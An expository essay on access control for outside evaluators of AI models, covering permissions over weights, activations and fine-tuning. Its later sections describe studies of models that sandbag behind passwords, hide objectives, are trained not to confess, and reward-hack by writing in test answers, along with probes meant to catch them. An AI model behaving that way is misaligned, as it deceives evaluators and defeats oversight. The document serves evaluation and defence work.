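# Formal Access Control for Outside Evaluators of AI Models: Weights, Activations and Fine-Tuning Rights

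## Who grants access, and what can be granted

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test by an organisation other than the company that trained it. That company (the developer) keeps the model on its own computers, and the testing organisation (the evaluator) can examine only what the developer allows. Access control is the part of computer security that turns such permissions into exact rules about who may do what, and to which data or machine. Computer scientists worked out much of its basic theory in the 1970s, for computers that many people shared. The theory fits outside evaluation rather well, because an evaluator also has a legitimate reason to use someone else's computer and can see things there that the owner wants to protect.

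### The parties and what they protect

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone build weapons or automate cyberattacks, whether it deceives or pursues goals its makers did not intend, and whether its safeguards survive an attack, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Private evaluators include METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks, and Apollo Research, which specialises in models that covertly pursue goals of their own. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union. Developers also have reasons to take part. Their industry body, the Frontier Model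 Forum (2025), expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement in-house expertise.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on the basis of its low score on tests of hacking skill. An outside evaluator has to find out whether the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability in a test. This is hard to tell from the score, because a model with no hacking skill and a model with hidden skill can produce the same wrong answers.

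What an outside evaluator can do depends on the access it gets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside evaluations so far have tested a saved version of the model through an API, a remote interface that takes in prompts and returns outputs. The paper argues for placing evaluators inside the company instead.

Developers have reasons to limit access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to keep private: the weights, which for the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce; the architecture and training methods, which competitors could copy; the training data; and the details of the safeguards, which would help an attacker bypass them. Developers also guard versions of the model that have had no safety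 training, which evaluators need to measure the upper limit of a dangerous ability.

Evaluators also have information to protect. If the developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the training data, and the next score will measure memorization. Bucknall and colleagues cite this concern as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark and never on the fully held-out set. Evaluators need to protect their methods too, because a developer who knows exactly what they measure can build a model to score well on it. The evaluator's independence is also at stake, since a verdict is hard to trust if the developer could watch every step of the evaluation or secretly release a different version from the one tested.

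Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation, where $P_M$ is what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ is what the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists if the two sets overlap ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$). The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private also overlaps with what the owner requires ($P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$). In the sandbagging test, the evaluator may want to see the model's inner workings, and the developer may want to see the questions to reproduce a failure. Until recently, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, either the evaluator had to hand over its prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights.

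### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text often about the size of a short word. A toy model might receive the words "Seven times eight is" and have to choose the next token from "56", "54" and "blue". It turns each token it receives into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which multiply and add them using numbers learned in training, called the **weights**. The lists that the layers produce are the **activations**. Activations change with every sentence, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further.

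Say the last layer produces the activation (2, 1). For each candidate token the model holds a pair of weights: (1, 1) for "56", (1, 0) for "54" and (0, −1) for "blue". Multiplying each pair with the activation, number by number, and adding up gives three raw scores, the **logits**: 3 for "56", 2 for "54" and −1 for "blue". A standard formula then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

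Here that comes to about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. The user sees only the text "56".

A **gradient** measures how much a chosen score changes when another number changes slightly. The score of "56" is its first weight times 2 plus its second weight times 1, so raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, and the gradient for that weight is 2. During training, the developer uses gradients to compute which way each weight should move to make the right answer more likely, moves all the weights a little, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a model that already works, perhaps on a few thousand hacking problems with their solutions. A **checkpoint** is a saved version of all the weights at one moment, so saving the result of a fine-tuning run creates a new one.

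If the toy model sandbagged, it would print "54". An evaluator who saw only the text would learn only that the answer was wrong. With the logits, the evaluator might notice that "56" was nearly as likely, and with the activations, they might find signs that the model had worked out the right product before printing the wrong one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access they require. Ordinary test questions need only queries, some automated attacks need probabilities or gradients, and studying a model's internal mechanisms needs weights and activations.

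Access to one part of a model can reveal another. In the toy model, the gradient of the "56" score with respect to the activation is (1, 1), which is the pair of weights for "56". Someone allowed to see gradients but not weights would still learn some of the weights.

### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gave the standard way to write down permissions. It uses a matrix with a row for each "domain" that can act and a column for each object that needs protection. A domain is any context with its own powers; in an evaluation, it can be a person with an account. Each cell lists the operations that the domain may perform on the object. If $A[d,x]$ is the cell for domain $d$ and object $x$, the system allows operation $r$ exactly when $r \in A[d,x]$.

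For the sandbagging test, a small matrix might look like this. It is an invented illustration and not any developer's real policy.

| | Checkpoint | Activations at layer 20 | Secret test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's tester | query | – | read, write |
| Evaluator's analyst | query | read | – |
| Developer's engineer | query, fine-tune, copy | read | – |

A *right* is permission to perform one operation on one object, such as reading the activations at layer 20. A *grant* is a set of rights given to named people for a stated purpose and period. The familiar black-box, grey-box and white-box levels each grant many cells of the matrix at once, whereas the matrix allows cells to be granted one at a time.

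Lampson's matrix also records who can grant access. A domain with the special entry "owner" for an object may add operations anywhere in that object's column. In the sandbagging test, both sides grant access. The developer owns the first two columns, and the evaluator owns the third, where it restricts the developer by leaving the engineer's cell empty. Lampson added a "copy flag", which determines whether the recipient of a right may pass it on. In the paper's example, domain 1 owns a file and has given read access to domains 2 and 3. Domain 2 holds the right with the flag and can give it to others, while domain 3 can only use it.

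The engineer's empty cell in the matrix means that the engineer has no right to read the secret questions, but this rule is harder to enforce than to write down. If the tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, they pass through machines that the developer controls.

### The reference monitor

Some component has to check each request against the matrix. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called it the reference monitor. The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious insider, a user with a valid account who writes programs to reach data the account isn't allowed to access. A malicious evaluator, or an intruder using an honest evaluator's account, would be in much the same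 position.

The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. The report then applied these conditions to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check most of the time the operating system was working on the user's behalf, which broke the second condition. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it failed the third condition, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze and test completely.

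In an outside evaluation, the natural place for a monitor is the developer's server that receives the evaluator's requests. If the analyst requests activations at layer 20, the server finds "read" in the cell and returns them, but it refuses a request for layer 21 because it finds no entry for that layer.

This works only while evaluators reach the model through the developer's server. An evaluator with a copy of the weights on its own machine can query the model, read every activation, compute gradients and fine-tune without any of those requests passing through the developer's monitor. "Copy" therefore differs from the other entries in the matrix, because granting it amounts to granting the rest. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction, describing an arrangement in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

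Anderson also made clear that a monitor relies on other safeguards to identify the user correctly and to protect the building and the communication lines. A thief who logs in with the analyst's password therefore gets the rights in the analyst's row.

### Least privilege, need-to-know and time limits

The matrix can express a careless policy as easily as a careful one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the usual source of advice on filling in the cells. It sets out eight design principles, offered more as warnings than as absolute rules.

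Most of the eight principles concern the mechanism. *Fail-safe defaults* means that access requires explicit permission, so an empty cell means refusal and a forgotten object stays closed. *Complete mediation* generalises Anderson's second condition by requiring the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are therefore suspicious of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two approvals where one would be risky, as when both the developer's security staff and the evaluator's lead must approve a fine-tuning run. *Open design* means that the mechanism does not rely on secrecy, so a sceptical evaluator can inspect the rules that bind it. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small, *least common mechanism* means that users share no more of the mechanism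 than they must, and *psychological acceptability* means making controls easy enough that people routinely use them correctly.

The remaining principle is **least privilege**, which says that every user and every program should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A grant meets this standard if removing any right from it would prevent the evaluator from doing the task. The stated purpose is to limit the damage that an accident or misuse can cause. More than one grant can meet this standard. If the evaluator could detect sandbagging either by reading activations or by fine-tuning, a minimal grant could include either right, and choosing between them would require comparing what each one exposes.

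**Need-to-know** comes from the handling of government secrets. The *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a decision by an authorised holder of information that a particular recipient needs it for official duties. A security clearance alone is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the rule as one example of least privilege, while a US definition on Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* page states that the two terms "express the same idea", with need-to-know applied to people and least privilege to processes.

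For outside evaluators, it is useful to separate least privilege, which governs operations, from need-to-know, which governs information. The analyst in the sandbagging test has a single right over the model's internals, to read activations at layer 20. Least privilege allows this because the test may be impossible without it. Need-to-know determines whether the analyst should see the activations for every prompt anyone sends to the model or only for the prompts in the test. It also covers what the analyst might learn about the model's training from a colleague's notes, without making any request to the server.

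**Time-bound access** adds an end date. Hurel and colleagues list it with least privilege and need-to-know among the established security principles behind their proposed controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that other industries commonly give auditors temporary accounts that disable automatically. Under all three rules, the analyst may read activations at layer 20, only for the sandbagging prompts, until the last day of the test. Without the end date, the analyst's account with the developer would stay open months after anyone needed it.

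A plain matrix has no place for that date, because each cell records only whether a right currently exists. Saltzer and Schroeder listed rules that ordinary file permissions could not express, including access on weekdays between nine and four, access to the average of some data but not to the data itself, and changes that need the agreement of two users. They proposed putting a program in front of the object to apply whatever conditions the owner had written. Revocation was even less settled, since Lampson's basic rules let an owner grant access to an object but not withdraw it, and his paper left open whether the rules should allow withdrawal.

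## Separate rights instead of access levels

Published proposals for evaluator access mostly use levels, such as "grey-box", rather than individual cells of the access matrix. Naming a level in a negotiation is quicker than listing permissions, but different proposals put different permissions in the same level.

### The published schemes

The later schemes build on a list of 19 forms of access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). Bucknall and Trager drew up the list to find out what "minimally sufficient access" for safety research would be. They used it to classify 66 research papers and also interviewed 12 researchers. The forms fall into five unranked groups: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" group that covers training data, earlier checkpoints, families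 of related models and general information.

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 taxonomy sorts the forms of access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. It also defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which combines access to the model, information about it and a minimum evaluation length. Hurel and colleagues borrow these labels and apply them to seven types of access: querying, reading internals, writing internals, configuration, training and evaluation data, connected tools, and computing infrastructure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories.

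The schemes treat fine-tuning quite differently. Some separate fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data from fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

| Scheme | Where it puts fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | A group of its own |
| Casper and colleagues | White-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box with custom data, white-box with a custom loss function |
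| Hurel and colleagues | Grey-box (AL2), with full write access in AL3 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Custom fine-tuning is outside the box |

An evaluator with a contract for "grey-box access" may or may not be allowed to fine-tune, depending on which paper the lawyers had read.

Shared labels don't solve this, because papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues' AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its tokens, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters. It leaves out logits and activations, although the same paper classes both as grey-box. Hurel and colleagues include logits and selected activations in AL2. They also include the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which Charnock and colleagues grant at AL1. The weights are the most valuable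 item. Hurel and colleagues put reading them in AL3, Casper and colleagues include copying them in white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues list neither.

Levels also rank access by how deep into the model an evaluator can look, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the access is. AL1 includes "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone who can only type prompts to such a version may get more help with a cyberattack than someone who can read every activation of the version meant for release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model this way. A right therefore has to specify the version of the model as well as the operation.

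### Eight rights over one checkpoint

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) points out that a privilege in security engineering is a clearly defined action. Machine learning therefore has to be divided into such actions before anyone can ask for the smallest set of them. The list below does this for a single checkpoint. It combines parts of the published schemes and is not a published standard.

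| Right | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Sample | Send prompts and receive text |
| Read logits | See the score of every possible next token |
| Read activations | See the numbers at chosen layers |
| Edit activations | Replace the numbers at chosen layers while the model runs |
| Query gradients | Ask how a score would change with chosen activations or weights |
| Fine-tune | Train a new checkpoint from this one |
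| Read weights | Run programs over the weights on the developer's machines |
| Copy weights | Take the weights away |

Some of these rights imply others. A set of rights implies another right if its holder can, without new permission, obtain everything that other right would provide.

An evaluator who can read logits can also sample, by converting the scores into probabilities, drawing a token, adding it to the prompt and repeating. With the toy model from the previous section, this produces "56" about 72 times in 100. An evaluator who can only sample can estimate the probabilities well from many samples, but can't recover the logits, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

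The right to read activations and the right to edit them are independent. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch what happens without learning the original values, and can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, without seeing the activations. One of their interviewees thought some work on model internals could be done with the values hidden. Another objected that the interface would still reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers.

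Rights can also give more access together than they do separately. Suppose an evaluator may edit the toy model's last activation and read its logits, but may not read activations or weights. If the evaluator sets the activation to (1, 0), the logits are 1, 1 and 0, which are the first weights of the three tokens. Setting it to (0, 1) gives the second weights, 1, 0 and −1, so two requests reveal all six weights of the last layer.

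The evaluator can now work out the activation for the original prompt too. If its two numbers are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the original logit of 3 for "56" gives $a_1 + a_2 = 3$ and the logit of 2 for "54" gives $a_1 = 2$, so the activation is (2, 1). The developer withheld two rights, but the evaluator now has the information both would have provided for this layer. In a large model the same procedure takes thousands of requests, and the earlier layers are harder to recover.

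Gradients can reveal both weights and activations. In the previous section, a gradient revealed two weights of the toy model. The gradient of the "56" score with respect to those two weights is (2, 1), which is the activation.

Fine-tuning only produces a new checkpoint, so the holder also needs to sample from that checkpoint to learn anything. If the fine-tuning service reports its loss, however, the holder can learn something about the model without sampling. The usual loss for one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the service reports a loss of 0.33 for "56" before the first training step, the holder can compute that $p$ was about 72 per cent.

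A program that can read all the weights and compute freely can run the model, so it can also sample, calculate logits, activations and gradients, and train a modified version in its own memory. A developer who wants the right to read weights to allow less than this has to restrict which programs the evaluator can run, for instance to an approved one that compares two checkpoints. The developer also has to limit what those programs can send out, because a program that can send out whatever it reads lets the evaluator copy the weights in instalments.

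The right to copy the weights implies every other right in the table, but it leaves out some things an evaluator may want. White-box access typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A copy of one checkpoint doesn't include the other checkpoints or the safety filters that the developer runs around the model.

### A definition of least privilege

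A grant $G$ is a set of rights from the list. Its closure, $\mathrm{cl}(G)$, is the set obtained by adding every right that $G$ implies, then every right that the enlarged set implies, and so on until nothing new appears. In the toy model, the closure of the grant containing "edit the last activation" and "read logits" also contains the rights to sample, to read the last layer's weights and to read its activations.

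Let $S_C$ be the collection of grants that suffice to test a claim $C$, such as "this model is not hiding hacking skill", to a standard that both sides have agreed. The grants that satisfy least privilege are then

$$\mathrm{Min}(C) = \{\,G \in S_C : \text{no } H \in S_C \text{ has } \mathrm{cl}(H) \subsetneq \mathrm{cl}(G)\,\}.$$

One lists the grants that suffice, replaces each with its closure, and crosses out any closure that strictly contains another on the list. The remaining grants are those from which nothing can be removed.

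Comparing closures avoids misjudging a grant by the number of rights it lists. A grant of only "copy weights" gives away far more than a grant of "sample", "read logits" and "read activations". Deleting "read activations" from a grant that includes "copy weights" takes nothing from the evaluator, who can still run the copy and read its activations.

The definition adapts one from *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), which concerns AI agents that need permission to use online services. In that paper, each permission authorises a fixed set of operations, and the "authority footprint" of a grant is the union of the sets its permissions authorise. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. A union would not work for model access, because it would miss what an evaluator can learn from editing activations and reading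 logits in combination.

Eight rights allow only 256 different grants (many more if each layer counts separately). A computer can list them all, but someone still has to judge whether each one suffices, which is the difficult part. The answer depends on the evaluator's resources as well as the rights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's probe. They found that these resources can partly replace one another, at rates that differ by task. Anyone who states that sampling is not enough to test a claim should therefore specify how many prompts and how much computing the evaluator would have.

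Goyal and colleagues also describe their scores as lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. One working method is enough to show that a grant suffices, but when a grant is called insufficient, it usually means only that nobody has found such a method yet. So a grant that was minimal last year can become excessive when someone publishes a test that needs less access.

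### When several grants are minimal

In the earlier example, the evaluator could detect sandbagging by reading activations at layer 20 or by fine-tuning, but not by sampling alone. Charnock and colleagues list both activations and fine-tuning (with a custom loss function) as access that could reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging. The example assumes that both methods work, but how well they do is an empirical question.

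Four grants on the list of those that suffice would be:

- sample and read activations at layer 20
- sample and fine-tune
- sample, read activations at layer 20 and fine-tune
- copy the weights

We can rule out the last two grants because their closures strictly contain those of smaller grants that also suffice. We keep both the activation grant and the fine-tuning grant because neither one's closure contains the other's.

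Xu found that such ties are common in some real permission systems. Xu generated tasks, each a set of related operations, from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each permission authorises, then computed every minimal grant for each task. Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and account data, had more than one minimal grant. For Google's services the figure was 3.2 per cent. Because the tasks were generated, agents in actual use may meet such ties more or less often.

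In one of Xu's examples, which resembles the sandbagging case, the permission that covers fewer operations allows more changes. To read the project details of BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can hold a permission that covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or a "read-only" permission that covers 565 operations, 61 of which change something.

A company can sometimes remove a tie by offering a finer permission. Xu points out that in principle this always works for the tasks in the study, because every sufficient grant contains all the operations of the task. A new permission covering only what two tied grants have in common would therefore still be sufficient, and it would be smaller than both. This fails for the sandbagging test, where the two grants share only sampling and sampling is not enough. As long as the two methods need different operations, dividing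 the rights more finely cannot produce a single smallest grant.

Finer rights are still worth having. The developer could run the evaluator's probe on its own server and return only the verdict, "sandbagging" or "not sandbagging", for each prompt. That reveals less than reading the activations, provided that the evaluator cannot submit enough probes to reconstruct the activations from the verdicts. If verdicts suffice for the test, the original activation grant is no longer minimal, and the choice is between granting verdicts and granting fine-tuning.

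If a grant covers only what the evaluator's plan requires, it won't allow for unexpected needs. In their later paper on embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues note that it may be hard to predict every form of access an evaluator will need. They also want the agreement to state access rights clearly, to make it harder for a developer to restrict access during a review or block the follow-up of a worrying finding. The agreement could address both concerns by starting with a minimal grant and specifying how the evaluator can ask for more.

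Xu tested this kind of gradual expansion on 23,448 simulated multi-step tasks, using Google's permissions. A program that took the narrowest available permission at each step reached a minimal grant for the whole task in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of cases. Xu attributes this to how Google's fine-grained permissions nest. Rights over a model combine less neatly, so each addition requires recomputing the closure of the whole grant.

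### What each right costs

To choose between minimal grants, the developer needs a cost $c$ for what each one exposes:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G \in \mathrm{Min}(C)} c(\mathrm{cl}(G))$$

The cost applies to the closure because the developer is exposed to everything the grant implies, whether or not the contract mentions it. If adding rights never lowers the cost, at least one of the lowest-cost sufficient grants is minimal, so the developer only needs to consider minimal grants.

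One published source of such costs is the Access–Risk Matrix that Hurel and colleagues produced for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025. In all, they drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI developers, and Google supported the project. The matrix crosses types of access with types of risk. A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The full matrix has eight rows, because it separates training data from evaluation results. Three of them bear most directly on the eight rights:

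| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Writing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone obtains a working copy | medium | high | medium |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | low | medium | – |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | – | – | high |
| Safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards | high | medium | high |
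| Weaponisation: someone uses the model to cause real harm | medium | medium | high |
| Accidental exposure: sensitive material leaks by mistake | low | high | medium |
| Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login | medium | medium | medium |
| Access persistence: access continues after it should have ended | medium | – | high |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to the internals carries the highest risk, because whoever has it can tamper directly with the model's behaviour. They rate querying and access to evaluation results lowest in risk overall. By that ranking, the developer in the sandbagging test should offer activations and refuse fine-tuning.

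The individual ratings are less decisive, because writing scores higher than reading on manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and persistence, but lower on theft, reconstruction and accidental exposure. A developer mainly worried about losing the model to a competitor could use the same table to justify offering fine-tuning. Xu ran into this problem when ranking pairs of minimal grants by four measures of risk, including how many operations a grant allows and how many of those change something. For 28.7 per cent of the Google pairs, and 15.7 to 23.4 per cent of the pairs in Microsoft's two main permission modes, two of the measures produced opposite rankings.

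The rows are also too broad to rate individual rights. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights. It is rated high for theft because someone could take the weights directly, but an evaluator who reads only the activations at layer 20 cannot do that. "Writing internals" covers fine-tuning, editing the weights and changing the safety controls. Hurel and colleagues explain that manipulation is so serious because the change persists and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate checkpoint and the developer deletes it after the test, no user ever uses the altered model. Safety bypass remains a risk, because the checkpoint may answer requests that the original would refuse until it is deleted. A developer would have to rate each right on each checkpoint to capture such differences.

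Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive". Some of the threats are hypothetical, and they want data from real evaluations to refine the matrix. A developer also can't add the ratings up, because no rule sets how many medium ratings equal a high one. It can still compare grants risk by risk and reject any that is no better than an alternative on any risk and worse on at least one. If several grants remain, someone has to decide which risks matter more. Xu recommends showing all the minimal alternatives to whoever approves the grant, so that the person accountable for the decision makes it knowingly. The evaluator should see them too, because two grants that meet the agreed standard may differ in how convincing a test they allow.

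## Evaluations that need activations, gradients or weights

The sandbagging example has so far assumed that an evaluator could catch the model by reading its activations at layer 20. Experiments only partly support this. On some other tasks, evaluators who could only prompt the model, but could do so freely, did better than evaluators who examined its internals.

### Measuring abilities

An evaluator can measure how often a model gets a question right by sampling its answers, but reading the logits takes fewer requests. For the toy model's 72 per cent on "56", sampling 100 answers gives an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 100}$, or about 4.5 percentage points, while reading the logits gives the exact figure from a single request. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who can offer only a short testing period could partly compensate by giving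 deeper access of this kind. Reading the logits saves requests when the answers are short. Breaking into a computer takes many steps, and the scores for the next token don't give the chance of success, so the evaluator has to run the whole task repeatedly.

Sandbagging is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that closely resembles the running example. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify them. In this phase the blue team could prompt the models and read their activations, but could not use gradients or train them. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a large model that imitated a much smaller one unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team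 also gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and named Cedar as the only one fit for release. It had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying prompts that might raise a hidden score, but some of these prompts also raised honest models' scores. Logits would probably not have exposed Cedar either, because the red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities as well as its text.

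The blue team also had **linear probes**, which turn an activation into a score with a simple formula. One way to build such a probe is to collect activations from two kinds of prompt, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the toy model's last activation averages (2, 1) for honest answers and (2, −1) for dishonest ones. The difference is (0, −2), which becomes $v = (0, -1)$ when scaled to length one. The score of a new activation $a = (a_1, a_2)$ is then

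$$s(a) = v \cdot a = -a_2.$$

A high score means the activation resembles the dishonest ones. The answer may still be honest, because the two sets of prompts can differ in ways other than honesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that some deception probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The probes worked on Cedar, giving raised scores on many of the tests, but failed on Oak. Even after the game, when they had the password, Taylor and colleagues found that probe scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it was not. Double negatives also triggered the probes. The blue team couldn't tell whether it was measuring deception or something else, so it gave the probes little weight and cleared Cedar.

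Oak is the better match for the running example because it hid only hacking skill. The red team had expected probes to struggle there, since a model can fail at hacking without stating anything false. The blue team did suspect Oak on the hacking challenges after one prompt raised its score by eight percentage points, but prompting had also produced the false alarms. Once the blue team was allowed to fine-tune the models, it caught Cedar. Two sandbaggers and one blue team are too few to give a detection rate. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, and a model that plans its sandbagging in written reasoning might be easier to catch. Still, a developer who gave evaluators access only to layer 20 for a test of hidden hacking skill would have little evidence that this access was enough.

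The game also shows that evaluators need activations for more than the test prompts. An honest model called Maple looked deceptive because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect vanished with a larger and more varied set. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs a set of at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that an alarm threshold gives no more than 5 per cent false alarms. This is the smallest $m$ for which $0.95^m \le 0.05$.

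Gao also found that a probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gao's probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in the material it was reading, and it had an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Gao considers that test too small to be conclusive. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64 and 72 per cent of cases at the same false-alarm level.

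### Finding hidden objectives

A model may also pursue an aim that its answers do not reveal. In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams with different access examined a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

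Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. In each investigation, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

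With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Each of three black-box tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's side of the conversation, and the third supplied the opening words of the model's answer. A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. Without those prompts, the three methods did no better than chat.

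Tools that used activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and success fell to 22.3 per cent overall. Models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the hardest group of models, no tool, black-box or internal, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

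Part of the problem was the investigator, an agent running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. Several models tended to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often name, revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A better investigator might learn more from the same access.

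*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar ranking with models that concealed a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Supplying the start of the answer, or having the model write the user's next message, uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. Two internal methods, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, also helped, though less. The logit lens applies the last layer's weights to an activation from a middle layer. If the toy model's middle layer held (2, 1) and its last layer (2, −1), the lens would show "56" while the model printed "54".

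The internal methods fell short partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the activations contain no trace of it. These methods had looked far better at finding the secret word in an earlier version of the experiment. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to narrow training data, which had biased the model's activations towards the secret, and corrected it by mixing in unrelated conversations. Experiments with planted secrets can therefore make internal methods look more effective than they are.

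These results show that the right to sample needs to be defined more exactly. The successful black-box methods all require control over the whole text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An ordinary chat window adds those markers itself, so a developer who grants sampling only through such a window withholds the most effective tools in both studies, even though providing them would expose no activations or weights.

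*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which has advantages of its own. An auditor can attribute an output to the system with certainty, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The blue team's doubts about its probes support this point. Black-box tests also still work after the developer changes the system's design. They cost less, so auditors can repeat them often, and they can cover situations that have not yet arisen. The paper accepts that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and proposes treating an audit as a statistical test in which auditors first set tolerable error rates and then determine what further access would achieve them.

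Casper and colleagues answer that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Understanding the model's computation could provide evidence that there are none. They concede that researchers had thoroughly understood how models compute only for simple tasks.

The clearest case for access to activations comes from an experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Two models denied having a particular hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure. Only one had the goal, so no reader could tell from the text which denial was a lie. A probe of their activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained the probe on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's statement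 contradicted what it had reason to believe. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so success depends heavily on the probe and its training data.

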